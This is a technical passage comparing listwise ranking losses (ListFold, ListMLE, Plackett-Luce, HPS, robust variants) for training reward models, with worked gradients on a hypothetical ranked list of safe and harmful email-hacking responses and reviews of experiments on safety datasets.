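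Zhang and colleagues prove in their first theorem that the sigmoid version is consistent with binary classification, in which a ranking counts as correct if the right items are in the top half. They take a fixed set of scores and find the assignment of scores to items that gives the lowest loss. This assignment always separates the halves correctly, but it doesn't give the correct order within them. In the email example, scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the right order give a loss of 0.36, leaving out the constant. Swapping the scores of C and D lowers the loss to 0.25, even though the model then rates the step-by-step instructions above the general description.

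A network whose scores are unconstrained can make even more mistakes. Suppose A, B, C and D get scores of 5, 2, 0 and 3. The loss is again 0.25, because A beats D by 2 and B beats C by 2. But D now scores higher than B, the one-sentence refusal, and no term in the loss compares the two. Shared weights or other rankings that pair the responses differently may prevent this mistake, but the loss on this list does not.

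### The exponential version and order sensitivity

The second theorem covers the exponential version. If the top and bottom halves already contain the right items, the loss is lowest when the items within each half are also in the correct order. Zhang and colleagues searched numerically for counterexamples and found none, so they suspect the condition is unnecessary.

For lists of four, one can show that they are right. The sum over all ordered pairs at stage 1 is the same for every arrangement of four fixed scores, so only the gap between the outer pair and the gap between the inner pair matter. There are six ways to choose the two outer scores, and in each case the loss is at least as high as when the highest and lowest scores are outside and the other two are in order.

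Both theorems concern a single observed ranking. The full definition of consistency in Xia and colleagues' work on ListMLE also covers cases where judges disagree, which these theorems don't address.

ListMLE is order-sensitive, meaning that swapping two scores towards the correct order always lowers the loss. Exponential ListFold lacks this property, as Zhang and colleagues show with the scores 5, 4, 1 and 0. The table lists the scores by true rank, with the correct arrangement in the last row, and includes two other losses for comparison.

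| Scores, from rank 1 to rank 4 | Pairs in the wrong order | ListFold, exponential | ListMLE | All pairs, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 4, 0 | 2 | 4.78 | 4.67 | 7.72 |
| 5, 1, 4, 0 | 1 | 6.65 | 3.42 | 3.72 |
| 5, 4, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The second row corrects the order of the top two items in the first row, but its ListFold loss is almost 2 higher. The swap widens the score gap between the outer pair from 1 to 5, but it also changes the inner pair's scores from 5 and 4 to 1 and 4, which puts that pair in the wrong order. The last stage of exponential ListFold contributes log(1 + e^(−2d)) to the loss, where d is the inner pair's score gap, so a gap of −3 contributes about 6.

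Zhang and colleagues think this could help, because a model that can't predict the whole ranking might do better with a loss that has a broader focus. For a reward model, though, it means that a falling ListFold loss doesn't guarantee fewer misordered pairs. Both versions are still convex in the scores, so if the network could adjust each score freely, training wouldn't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

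### Multiplying two opposite models

A more obvious way to emphasise both ends is to multiply the probabilities of best-first stages by those of worst-first stages. Zhang and colleagues describe a version that uses the first half of each, so four responses give two best-first and two worst-first stages. The correct order still gives the lowest loss. The loss is also symmetric, so in the email example, scoring D highest and scoring A lowest each add 5.76 to the loss.

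But the product is not a probability distribution over rankings. If all four scores are equal, each of the 24 rankings gets 1/12 from the best-first stages and 1/12 from the worst-first stages. The product is 1/144 for each ranking, so the total is 1/6 instead of 1. By the reversibility results, the two models being combined also can't both describe the same judge unless the judge is indifferent. Exponential ListFold avoids both problems by treating the choice of best and worst as one event.

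Another option is to train two models, one on the normal rankings and one on the reversed rankings. Zhang and colleagues tested this as a baseline, using the first model to pick stocks to buy and the second to pick stocks to bet against. On average, 0.42 stocks per week appeared in both sets of picks.

### What happened in the stock market

The experiment used weekly data on 80 Chinese stocks and tested the strategies over 320 weeks. Each strategy bought the top eight stocks and bet against the bottom eight. After trading costs, exponential ListFold returned 38% a year above the risk-free rate, compared with 26% for both the sigmoid version and the two-model baseline, and 20% for ListMLE.

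These average weekly returns, measured before costs, don't show that ListFold is a better ranking loss. The difference between exponential ListFold and the two-model baseline has a t-statistic of 1.45, which is below the usual threshold for significance. The results also depend on how many weeks of data each training step used. The main comparison used 32, which happened to be the best setting for exponential ListFold and the worst for ListMLE.

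| Weeks per training step | ListFold, exponential | ListMLE |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.57% | 0.86% |
| 16 | 0.73% | 0.82% |
| 32 | 1.08% | 0.75% |
| 64 | 0.99% | 0.88% |
| 128 | 0.84% | 0.76% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute ListFold's poor results with small steps to non-convexity. The loss itself is convex in the scores, so the neural network or noise is a more likely cause.

The next table shows how accurately each loss ranked the two ends, which is more relevant to harmful responses. It gives NDCG for the top eight stocks, and for the bottom eight with the ranking reversed.

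| Loss | Top eight | Bottom eight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListMLE | 0.183 | 0.324 | 0.254 |
| ListMLE on reversed rankings | 0.244 | 0.280 | 0.262 |
| ListFold, exponential | 0.229 | 0.301 | 0.265 |

With exponential worths, training ListMLE on reversed rankings is equivalent to using the reverse Plackett-Luce model. The results then match the gradients, with the best-first loss more accurate at the bottom, the worst-first loss more accurate at the top, and ListFold in between at both ends. The two-model baseline therefore used each model at its weaker end. Using ListMLE for the bottom and the reversed model for the top would have given an average of 0.284, higher than ListFold's. These scores come from one dataset and have no error bars, so they support the derivation but are not conclusive.

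### The losses side by side

The first comparison table shows the gradients when all four email responses have the same score.

| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListMLE | −0.75 | −0.42 | +0.08 | +1.08 |
| ListMLE, stage weights 1, 2, 3 | −0.75 | −1.08 | −0.58 | +2.42 |
| Reverse Plackett-Luce | −1.08 | −0.08 | +0.42 | +0.75 |
| ListFold, exponential | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
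| ListFold, sigmoid | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| All pairs, summed | −1.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | +1.50 |

The losses are on different scales, and a developer can rescale any of them by changing the learning rate, so the pattern within a row matters more than the size of the numbers.

The one advantage of the reverse loss here is that it lowers the milder harmful response more than ListMLE does early in training. Both losses push the two harmful responses down by a total of 1.17, but the reverse loss divides that push more evenly.

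The results change when the reward model makes a serious mistake. The next table shows how much each loss rises when the model scores D highest (A, B, C and D get 2, 1, 0 and 3) or A lowest (they get 0, 3, 2 and 1).

| Loss | D scored highest | A scored lowest |
|---|---|---|
| ListMLE | +5.50 | +3.00 |
| ListMLE, stage weights 1, 2, 3 | +12.73 | +3.00 |
| Reverse Plackett-Luce | +3.00 | +5.50 |
| ListFold, exponential | +4.00 | +4.00 |
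| ListFold, sigmoid | +1.26 | +1.26 |
| All pairs, summed | +6.00 | +6.00 |

A policy trained on the reward model will tend to produce whatever scores highest, so scoring D highest is the more dangerous error. ListMLE penalises it almost twice as heavily as the opposite error, and the late-stage weights raise that ratio to more than four. The reverse model penalises it only about half as heavily as the opposite error, so it protects against it less than plain ListMLE does, even though it starts with the worst response.

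Like ListMLE, the other losses almost stop pushing D down once it scores far below the rest. If A, B, C and D score 3, 2, 1 and −5, the push on D is below 0.01 for every loss in the table.

Smaller mistakes show which positions in the list each loss penalises most heavily. This table starts from the correct scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and swaps two neighbouring scores.

| Loss | A and B swapped | B and C swapped | C and D swapped |
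|---|---|---|---|
| ListMLE | +0.76 | +0.81 | +1.00 |
| ListMLE, stage weights 1, 2, 3 | +0.52 | +1.44 | +3.00 |
| Reverse Plackett-Luce | +1.00 | +0.81 | +0.76 |
| ListFold, exponential | +0.89 | +2.00 | +0.89 |
| ListFold, sigmoid | −0.11 | +1.00 | −0.11 |
| All pairs, summed | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

Late-stage weights put most of their extra emphasis on the swap between C and D, although the swap between B and C matters most for safety. Exponential ListFold penalises the swap between B and C more than twice as heavily as the other swaps, because its last stage compares these two middle responses and doubles the gap between them.

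This strictness helps only if the boundary between acceptable and harmful responses falls in the middle of the list. If the list contained three refusals and one set of instructions, the important swap would be between ranks 3 and 4. ListFold would penalise that swap less than half as heavily as a swap between two refusals, while ListMLE and the late-stage weights would penalise it most heavily.

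## Are the lowest ranks reliable, and do they hold the harmful responses?

Putting more weight on the bottom of a ranking helps only if judges rank the bottom carefully and put the harmful responses there, and they may not do either. Judges of safety data agree fairly well on whether a response is harmful, but much less on which of two responses is more harmful. Judges can also rank gibberish, a wrong answer or a needless refusal last.

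The gradients and fitted gaps for the email example are again original calculations.

### Do people rank their lower choices carelessly?

Economists and marketing researchers have studied the reliability of lower ranks since the 1980s, using surveys in which people rank products. If the Plackett-Luce model is right, the first choice alone, the first two choices and the whole ranking should all give about the same estimated scores, with more precision from longer rankings. Chapman and Staelin found in 1982 that the estimates changed with the number of ranks used. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, found that the gaps between scores shrank as they added lower ranks, as if people chose more randomly further down the ranking.

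Chapman and Staelin's remedy was to test whether the stages give the same estimates and to drop the later ones if they don't. Hausman and Ruud kept every stage but let the noise grow down the list, which amounts to multiplying the scores at stage i by a factor λᵢ that gets smaller:

$$P(\text{choose } i \text{ at stage } i)=\frac{e^{\lambda_i s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{\lambda_i s_j}}$$

Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, instead allowed the effects of their variables to differ between the first four choices and the later ones. *Rank-heterogeneous Preference Models for School Choice* (2023) gives each of the first k ranks its own set of parameters.

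In the email example, with all four scores equal, the two older remedies change the gradients as follows.

| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListMLE | −0.75 | −0.42 | +0.08 | +1.08 |
| Noisier late stages (λ = 1, 0.75, 0.5) | −0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| First two stages only | −0.75 | −0.42 | +0.58 | +0.58 |

Without the last stage, the loss still pushes the harmful responses, C and D, below A and B, and the total push on them stays at 1.17. But it no longer trains the reward model to tell which of the two is worse. With these values of λ, the noisier-stages model happens to remove all of ListMLE's extra emphasis on the bottom.

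Some people may rank a whole list well, while others can only pick a favourite. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, warn that using complete rankings from the latter can bias the estimates substantially. Their model infers each person's ability to rank from the data. An earlier version, by van Dijk, Fok and Paap (2007), infers this ability using hidden groups, each with a different assumed ability.

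This approach has a drawback for safety because the worse the reward model's mistake, the more the loss attributes the judge's ranking to guessing. In a simplified version, 70% of judges can order C and D and the other 30% guess. If the reward model wrongly scores D three points above C and a judge ranks D last, the final stage of ListMLE would push D's score down by 0.95. The mixed model pushes it down by only 0.17, because it treats the ranking as probably a guess.

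If the gaps between options' estimated scores shrink when lower ranks are included, that doesn't prove that people ranked carelessly. *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* (Yan and Yoo, 2014) gives an example in which everyone ranks three options exactly as they perceive them, but the noise in their perceptions follows a normal distribution instead of the Gumbel distribution that the Plackett-Luce model assumes. With the worst option fixed at zero, the first choices alone give the other two scores of 2.33 and 1.30. The full rankings give 1.97 and 0.95, which are 15% and 27% lower.

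*Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) proposes an estimator that doesn't assume a particular noise distribution. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of rankings, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for ListMLE.

It is also unclear how far results about products apply to harmful text, because safety judges are told to look for the worst responses, while shoppers have little reason to think hard about the sixth-best phone.

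### What safety judges agree on

Flagrant harm should be easy to recognise, and the agreement figures in *BeaverTails* (2023) give this some support. Crowdworkers marked each response in the dataset safe or unsafe, then compared responses to the same prompt. In the larger release, an average of 3.34 people judged each response.

| Judgement | Agreement between crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| Is this response safe? | 81.7% |
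| Which response is more helpful? | 62.4% |
| Which response is less harmful? | 60.9% |

About 55% of the responses were unsafe, so people who guessed at those rates would agree on the safety label about half the time, much as they would when comparing two responses. The label is therefore far more reliable than the comparison. Some of the disagreement about harmlessness may come from pairs in which both responses were safe and differed little. Even so, the figures weaken the case for heavier weights on the late stages, because those weights mostly emphasise the order of C and D.

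The safety label can also be unreliable, especially for borderline responses. *CourtGuard* (2026) re-judged responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a related dataset, under a different safety standard. Most of the labels that changed belonged to responses that presented facts neutrally but could still help someone do harm. Response C, the general description of how people trick others out of passwords, is borderline in the same way. A judge would probably recognise D as unsafe at once, but might be unsure whether C is safe.

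### What else comes last

The lowest-ranked response to a harmless question is usually useless. Suppose a user asks how to reset their own email password, and the four responses are correct instructions, incomplete instructions, wrong instructions and a refusal. A judge could reasonably rank the refusal last. None of these responses is dangerous, but a loss that emphasises the bottom of the ranking would then penalise refusing most.

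This can undo what the reward model learns from harmful requests. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of this list and the ex-partner list, and one feature in the network's last layer detects refusals regardless of the prompt. When all scores are equal, the gradient for that feature's weight is the sum of the gradients for the refusals.

| Loss | Ex-partner list (A and B refuse) | Password list (last response refuses) | Sum |
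|---|---|---|---|
| ListMLE | −1.17 | +1.08 | −0.08 |
| ListMLE, stage weights 1, 2, 3 | −1.83 | +2.42 | +0.58 |

ListMLE slightly raises the score for refusing, while the version that gives later stages more weight lowers it. The example shows how emphasising the bottom of the ranking can make a reward model less cautious, at least early in training. The conflict should fade as training continues, because a large network can learn that refusals are good for some prompts and bad for others.

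Mixed criteria also make a single list hard to interpret, because the ranking doesn't record which standard the judge used. If one response to the ex-partner request is gibberish, a judge who cares about usefulness may rank it below D, while one who cares about harm would rank it far above D.

Judging helpfulness and harmfulness separately avoids this. Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, HH-RLHF, separates them by prompt. Crowdworkers compared helpfulness in open-ended conversations and harmfulness in conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, according to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026). BeaverTails has both comparisons for the same responses. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) also collected both, along with a single preference in which annotators weighed the two qualities against each other. Their 265,000 question-and-answer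 pairs are labelled for 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity.

Harmless responses in such data are not always good ones. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) ran a classifier on the BeaverTails conversations that annotators had marked harmless, and the classifier labelled 19% of them unhelpful. A single ranking for both helpfulness and harmlessness could place these unhelpful responses next to the harmful ones. A ranking for harmlessness alone would tie them with the helpful harmless responses, so separate rankings need a way to handle ties.

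### Ties and partial orders

ListMLE does not allow ties, so if C and D are equally harmful, the judge still has to put one of them last. When judges break ties at random, the errors average out over many lists and only add noise. Consistent tie-breaking does more damage. If judges always put the longer of two equally harmful responses last, the reward model learns to penalise length, and the loss keeps falling as the false gap widens. Turner and colleagues describe the extreme case in stock-car racing, where four drivers finished last in every race they entered and the best-fitting score for each was minus infinity. Their software prevents this by adding imaginary wins and losses against a "ghost" competitor.

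Allison and Christakis assume that tied items do have an order but that the researcher doesn't know it, so they add up the probabilities of every order that fits. For two tied responses with worths v_a and v_b, and a total worth R for everything ranked below them, this gives

$$P=\frac{v_a}{v_a+v_b+R}\cdot\frac{v_b}{v_b+R}+\frac{v_b}{v_a+v_b+R}\cdot\frac{v_a}{v_a+R}$$

If the tie is at the bottom, R is zero and the sum is 1, which has the same effect as dropping the last stage. The same applies to responses that a judge leaves unranked. If all the responses tie, the whole list has a probability of 1 and provides no training signal. Four equally harmful responses therefore need a safety label or an anchor.

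The unique-ratings loss in *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* starts from ratings, such as 0 for harmful and 1 for acceptable. Each response competes only against responses with lower ratings, never against its equals:

$$L=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(2^{g_j}-1\right)\left[\log\left(e^{s_j}+\sum_{k:\,g_k<g_j}e^{s_k}\right)-s_j\right]$$

Here g_j is the rating of response j, M is the number of different ratings, and the inner sum covers the responses rated below j. Responses with the lowest rating add nothing to the outer sum. The expression is a loss, not the logarithm of a true probability. With four equal scores and two responses at each of two ratings, the implied probabilities of the six possible groupings add up to 2/3 instead of 1.

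The next table compares the gradients when A, B, C and D score 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Treatment of the list | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full order (ListMLE) | −0.36 | −0.10 | +0.06 | +0.39 |
| C and D tied, summing over orders | −0.36 | −0.10 | +0.33 | +0.12 |
| A and B rated 1, C and D rated 0 (unique ratings) | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.36 | +0.13 |

Both alternatives move most of the downward push from D to C, the harmful response with the better chance of passing a filter. The unique-ratings loss also pushes B up harder, so it separates acceptable from harmful responses by raising B as well as lowering C. It needs only the kind of judgement that the BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed on most. With several levels of severity, however, its built-in weights favour the top of the ranking. For ratings of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 7, 3 and 1, and a developer concerned about harm would want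 to change them.

Other models treat a tie as a real outcome. In the Davidson-Luce model, which Turner and colleagues use, two responses tie with probability

$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{\delta\sqrt{v_av_b}}{v_a+v_b+\delta\sqrt{v_av_b}}$$

where δ sets how common ties are. With δ = 1, the probability is 33% for equal scores and 18% for a gap of 3, so a recorded tie pulls the two scores together. Summing over orders doesn't do this directly for a tie at the bottom, since no term then compares C with D.

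*Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (Henderson, 2022) models each item as a biased coin and ranks items by how many flips they need to get a head, so items tie when they need the same number. This model seems a poor fit for harmful responses, because it makes ties between weak items rare. Two items that each have a 50% chance of heads tie with probability 33%, but this falls to 5% when each has a 10% chance.

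### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write several versions of the same answer, and ListMLE's gradients depend on which answer is duplicated. Suppose all the scores in the email list are equal and we add a near-copy of D, which the judge ranks just below the original. The gradient for C, a harmful response, changes from +0.08 to −0.22, so the loss now raises C's score instead of lowering it. If we add a near-copy of B instead, the gradient for C becomes +0.28, so the loss lowers C's score more strongly than it did without the copy.

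Copies also distort the final scores, even with unlimited data. Suppose judges prefer B to C 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1, and always rank a copy next to its original. The table shows the gap each loss produces if a response and its copy share a score.

| Responses in the list | Gap between B and C, Plackett-Luce | Gap, all-pairs |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1.00 | 1.00 |
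| B, C and a copy of C | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| B, a copy of B, and C | 1.33 | 1.00 |

Under the Plackett-Luce model, C should sometimes rank between B and B's copy. If it never does, the fitted gap between B and C shifts to compensate. The all-pairs loss isn't affected because B still beats C in 73% of the pairs. Removing the copies before the list goes to the judge would help, but marking them as tied would not, because the sum over orders uses the same denominators.

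A more flexible network can't fix this, because the problem lies in how the model turns scores into probabilities. In *Generalized Engression Models*, Shen, Guo and Bach (2026) simulated rankings of three items that violate Luce's axiom. The Plackett-Luce model couldn't match the probabilities of the six possible orders, whether its scores were linear or flexible curves. A generative model that doesn't assume the axiom matched them closely.

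### A loss that allows for wrong rankings

Label errors at the bottom are expensive for ListMLE: wrongly ranking A last raises the loss almost twice as much as wrongly ranking D first. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, propose a loss for unreliable rankings. They assume that the observed ranking may be wrong and let an imaginary adversary move up to a share ρ of the probability from it to any other rankings. Training then minimises the worst loss the adversary can cause. (The set of allowed distributions is a total-variation ball of radius ρ.)

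The adversary does best by moving the whole share to the single ranking with the highest loss, so the robust loss splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{robust}}=(1-\rho)\,L(\text{observed ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}}L$$

Wu and colleagues prove that the ranking with the highest loss puts the responses in ascending order of their current scores, so the maximum can be found without checking all K! rankings. In the email example, this ranking is D, C, B, A, which has a loss of 7.161. With ρ = 0.1, the robust loss is 0.9 × 1.161 + 0.1 × 7.161, or 1.761.

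The second term discourages large gaps between scores. For two responses in the right order, the robust loss is lowest at a gap of log((1−ρ)/ρ), which is 2.20 for ρ = 0.1, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap widens. This limits how far below the others a harmful response can fall. The robust loss still corrects serious mistakes by the reward model. If the model scores D highest and the judge ranks it last, the push on D drops only from 2.44 under the ordinary loss to 2.40. The reduction is just as small when the judge is wrong, so the robust loss gives A almost no immediate protection from being mistakenly ranked last.

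Wu and colleagues trained policies directly on rankings of four responses from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, after corrupting some of the rankings. Near-tie corruption swaps the two adjacent responses with the closest ratings. Top-rank corruption moves a lower-ranked response to first place. The table shows how well the implicit rewards of Qwen3-8B matched clean rankings, measured by Kendall's τ. A τ of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

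| Training rankings | Pairs (DPO) | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie, 40% corrupted | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie, all corrupted | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank, 40% corrupted | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank, all corrupted | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Swapping near-ties did little damage even when it affected every ranking, which suggests that forcing an order on similar responses does little harm. Across this model and a smaller one, the robust loss with ρ = 0.05 beat plain Plackett-Luce in all eight corrupted conditions, mostly by small margins. With ρ = 0.10 it did worse in seven of the eight, so the benefit depends on tuning ρ.

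In a second experiment, the policy wrote its own responses during training and a fixed reward model ranked them. GPT-4 preferred the 8-billion-parameter policy's output to the dataset's chosen response 23.8% of the time with plain rankings of four, and 28.9% with ρ = 0.05. With pairs, the rate also rose, from 25.0% to 27.7%.

Wu and colleagues expected errors at the top ranks to be the severe ones, because the first stage chooses from the whole list. They didn't test the opposite error, where a good response is moved to last place. The ListMLE arithmetic suggests that this error would do more harm.

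## What have experiments found about ranking losses and unsafe outputs?

Experiments have not yet shown whether emphasising the bottom of a ranking makes a language model's outputs safer. The study that criticises Plackett-Luce training most directly reports better policies from a loss that only compares the best response with the others, but it doesn't report how often those policies wrote something harmful. Another study found that policies trained on whole lists learned the order of dangerous responses far better than policies trained on pairs, but only on one of two datasets. None of the four studies discussed here compares best-first, worst-first and two-ended losses on a separate reward model with harmful responses at the bottom of its rankings.

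The figures for the email example are original calculations, as are the comparison of precision and the derivation of a built-in margin below.

### Does ranking harmful responses teach a model to prefer them?

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *HPS* that the Plackett-Luce loss handles harmful responses badly because its later stages treat the milder of two harmful responses as a winner. In the email example, stage 3 trains the model to score C, the general description of password theft, above D, the step-by-step instructions, but Zou and colleagues want a model to reject both.

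But a reward model can satisfy all three stages and still score C far below any acceptable response. The first two stages put C below both refusals. Stage 3 depends only on the gap between the scores of C and D, and training can widen that gap by lowering D's score.

The objection is stronger early in training and when most of the list is harmful. At equal scores, ListMLE lowers C with a gradient of only 0.08. If the list contained one refusal and three harmful responses, the loss would initially raise the mildest harmful response, with a gradient of −0.42. Long lists make this worse. In a ranking of 100 responses with equal scores, ListMLE initially raises the top 63, so if only the top ten were acceptable, it would raise 53 harmful responses.

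In a separate reward model, this temporarily changes the relative scores. It is a bigger concern when developers train a policy directly, because it makes the policy more likely to write those responses.

### What a best-against-the-rest loss discards

The alternative that Zou and colleagues start from has the best response compete once against all the others:

$$L_{\text{best}}=\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j}-s_1$$

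This loss uses only the first stage of ListMLE. At equal scores, the gradients for A to D are −0.75, +0.25, +0.25 and +0.25, so it pushes C's score down three times as hard as ListMLE does. A harmful response counts as a winner only if it is ranked first.

The drawback is that the loss does not depend on the order of B, C and D. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it is 0.440. If B and D swap scores, it is still 0.440, even though the model now gives the step-by-step instructions a higher score than a refusal. The loss therefore discards both the relative severity of harmful responses and, unless it falls right after the best response, the boundary between acceptable and harmful ones.

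The best-against-the-rest loss also penalises the most dangerous mistake, scoring D highest, less than ListMLE does. That mistake adds 1.00 to the best-against-the-rest loss and 5.50 to the ListMLE loss. Scoring A lowest adds 3.00 to both.

Using only the first choice from each ranking also wastes data if judges follow the Plackett-Luce model. When four responses have equal true scores, the best-against-the-rest loss needs about 2.6 times as many rankings as ListMLE to estimate the scores equally well. The difference is smaller if judges rank the lower places carelessly.

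For prompts with several acceptable responses, Zou and colleagues suggest adding a second term that compares the second-best response with those ranked below it. If the two terms count equally and the extra weights described next are left out, this is the same as keeping the first two stages of ListMLE. In the email example, the second term would put B back above C and D, but the developer has to know how many responses in each list are acceptable.

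### Hard Preference Sampling

The full method, Hard Preference Sampling (HPS), gives the rejected responses different weights:

$$L_{\text{HPS}}=-\log\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+(K-1)\sum_{j=2}^{K}q_j\,e^{s_j}},\qquad q_j=\frac{e^{\gamma r_j}}{\sum_{k=2}^{K}e^{\gamma r_k}}$$

Here r_j is the rating that an existing reward model gives response j, and γ controls how much the ratings matter. A large positive γ concentrates the loss on "hard" rejected responses, which the reward model rates almost as highly as the best one. The idea comes from contrastive learning, where near-misses are often the most useful examples. Zou and colleagues reason that if a model can reject the hardest response, it can reject the others more easily.

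In their experiments, γ rose in steps from −5 to 5 during training. The table shows how this affects the email list when the policy's current scores are all equal and the existing reward model rates the responses 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| γ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.75 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.74 |
| 0 | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | −0.75 | +0.50 | +0.18 | +0.07 |
| 5 | −0.75 | +0.74 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

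Training begins by pushing down the worst response and ends by pushing down the second-best. In this list the second-best response is a refusal, so by the end the loss pushes down a safe response and barely affects the two harmful ones. The method suits lists where every response below the first is harmful, which is roughly the situation Zou and colleagues describe. They say they can't guarantee that any response below the first is free of undesirable content, so they treat all of them as rejected.

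They also offer two theoretical arguments. The first is that as γ grows without limit, the loss approaches one that depends only on the hardest rejected response, and minimising a version of that loss maximises the gap between the best response and its closest competitor. The second compares error bounds for m prompts, which are proportional to K/√m for HPS and K²/√m for Plackett-Luce, so they conclude that HPS estimates are closer to the truth.

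That conclusion doesn't follow, because a looser upper bound on an error doesn't mean a larger error. The Plackett-Luce bound builds on the proof by Zhu and colleagues, who suspected their own bound was loose.

### What the HPS experiments measured

Zou and colleagues trained policies directly, without training a separate reward model. They started from a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and used two preference datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each prompt, they generated 100 responses and scored them with an existing reward model. They combined three ways of using the rankings (Plackett-Luce, pairs and HPS) with five methods of direct preference training. Their pairwise baseline compared the best response with the worst.

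The next table shows the results for direct preference optimisation. For each test prompt, the reward margin is the preferred response's log probability ratio minus the rejected response's, so a negative margin means that training has favoured the rejected response.

| Measure | Plackett-Luce | Pairs | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward margin, HH-RLHF | −0.80 | 0.35 | 2.72 |
| Reward margin, PKU-SafeRLHF | −6.85 | −5.44 | −5.36 |
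| Independent reward model's score, HH-RLHF | 0.430 | 0.431 | 0.430 |
| Independent reward model's score, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.407 |
| Human quality score, out of 5 | 3.69 | 3.82 | 3.93 |
| Training time, GPU hours | 168 | 63 | 64 |

HPS takes less computing time than Plackett-Luce because it samples one rejected response per prompt instead of processing all of them. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the language model Qwen2.5-72B rated the HPS policy's answers better than the Plackett-Luce policy's 58% of the time and worse 10% of the time.

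The evidence about safety is much weaker. Zou and colleagues interpret a higher reward margin as less harmful generation, but the margin compares the probabilities of two fixed responses and doesn't measure what the policy writes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the more safety-focused dataset, HPS barely improves the margin over pairs and has the lowest score from the independent reward model. Oddly, policies trained on HH-RLHF had positive margins on PKU-SafeRLHF (5.73 for HPS), while policies trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself had negative ones.

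The human raters and Qwen2.5 considered correctness, helpfulness, safety and clarity, but the published scores combine all four. The researchers also sampled five responses from each policy and reported the highest-scoring one for each metric, so a policy that produced four harmful responses and one good one could score well.

### A margin built into the loss

The larger margins may come from a feature of the formula that has nothing to do with harm. If a developer samples one rejected response y and keeps the factor K−1, as the formula implies, the HPS loss becomes

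$$\log\left(1+(K-1)\,e^{s_y-s_1}\right)=-\log\sigma\bigl(s_1-s_y-\log(K-1)\bigr)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a target margin of log(K−1). The gradient of the ordinary loss falls to half its maximum when the two scores are equal, whereas with 100 responses, the gradient of the HPS loss falls to half its maximum only when the best response leads by 4.6.

When Zou and colleagues varied the number of responses per prompt on HH-RLHF, the margin of the HPS policies grew with the built-in target. The measured margins omit the factor β, so they are on a different scale from the target.

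| Responses per prompt | Built-in target | Measured margin, pairs | Measured margin, HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.39 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 3.89 | 0.28 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 4.60 | 0.35 | 2.72 |

More responses also supply harder rejected examples, so the table can't separate the two explanations. The advantage of HPS also looks fragile when β, the penalty on drifting from the starting model, is raised. All the results above use a weak penalty, β = 0.1, and the HPS policy drifted further than the pairwise one. At β = 0.25, the margins were −0.15 for HPS and −0.21 for the pairwise policy, and at β = 1 the pairwise policy was marginally ahead.

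Zou and colleagues did not test the plain best-against-the-rest loss by itself, so the experiments can't show whether dropping the later Plackett-Luce stages helped, or whether the gains came from the weights, the sampling or the margin.

### Whole lists preserved the order of dangerous responses

Training a model to rank rejected responses against one another requires a loss that teaches their order. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. The researchers trained policies directly and scored each response by its average log-probability per token. On held-out lists, they checked how often the three rejected responses were in the right order relative to one another.

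| Training on the driving lists | Rejected pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Best response against one alternative | 17–27% |
| Imitating the best response, with no ranking loss | 42% |
| All pairs | about 58% |
| Plackett-Luce, three responses | about 58% |
| Plackett-Luce, four responses | 82–92% |

Policies trained on the best response and one alternative did worse than guessing, tending to rate the most dangerous responses above the milder ones. One possible explanation is that the alternative was often a near-miss, so training lowered the near-misses most and left the worst responses where they were. HPS has the same structure late in training, when it compares the best response almost entirely with the second-best, so it is worth testing whether HPS policies can still tell mild from severe harm.

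The four-response result fits the ListMLE gradients, because in the main run the rejected responses fell in order of how many stages they had lost.

The poor result for the all-pairs loss is harder to explain, because that loss also trains on the order of the rejected responses. When all scores are equal, it pushes the scores of B, C and D towards the right order, as ListMLE does. The difference of more than 24 percentage points is much larger than expected from the gradients. Li and colleagues repeated their main settings with extra random seeds but ran most others once, so the comparison needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

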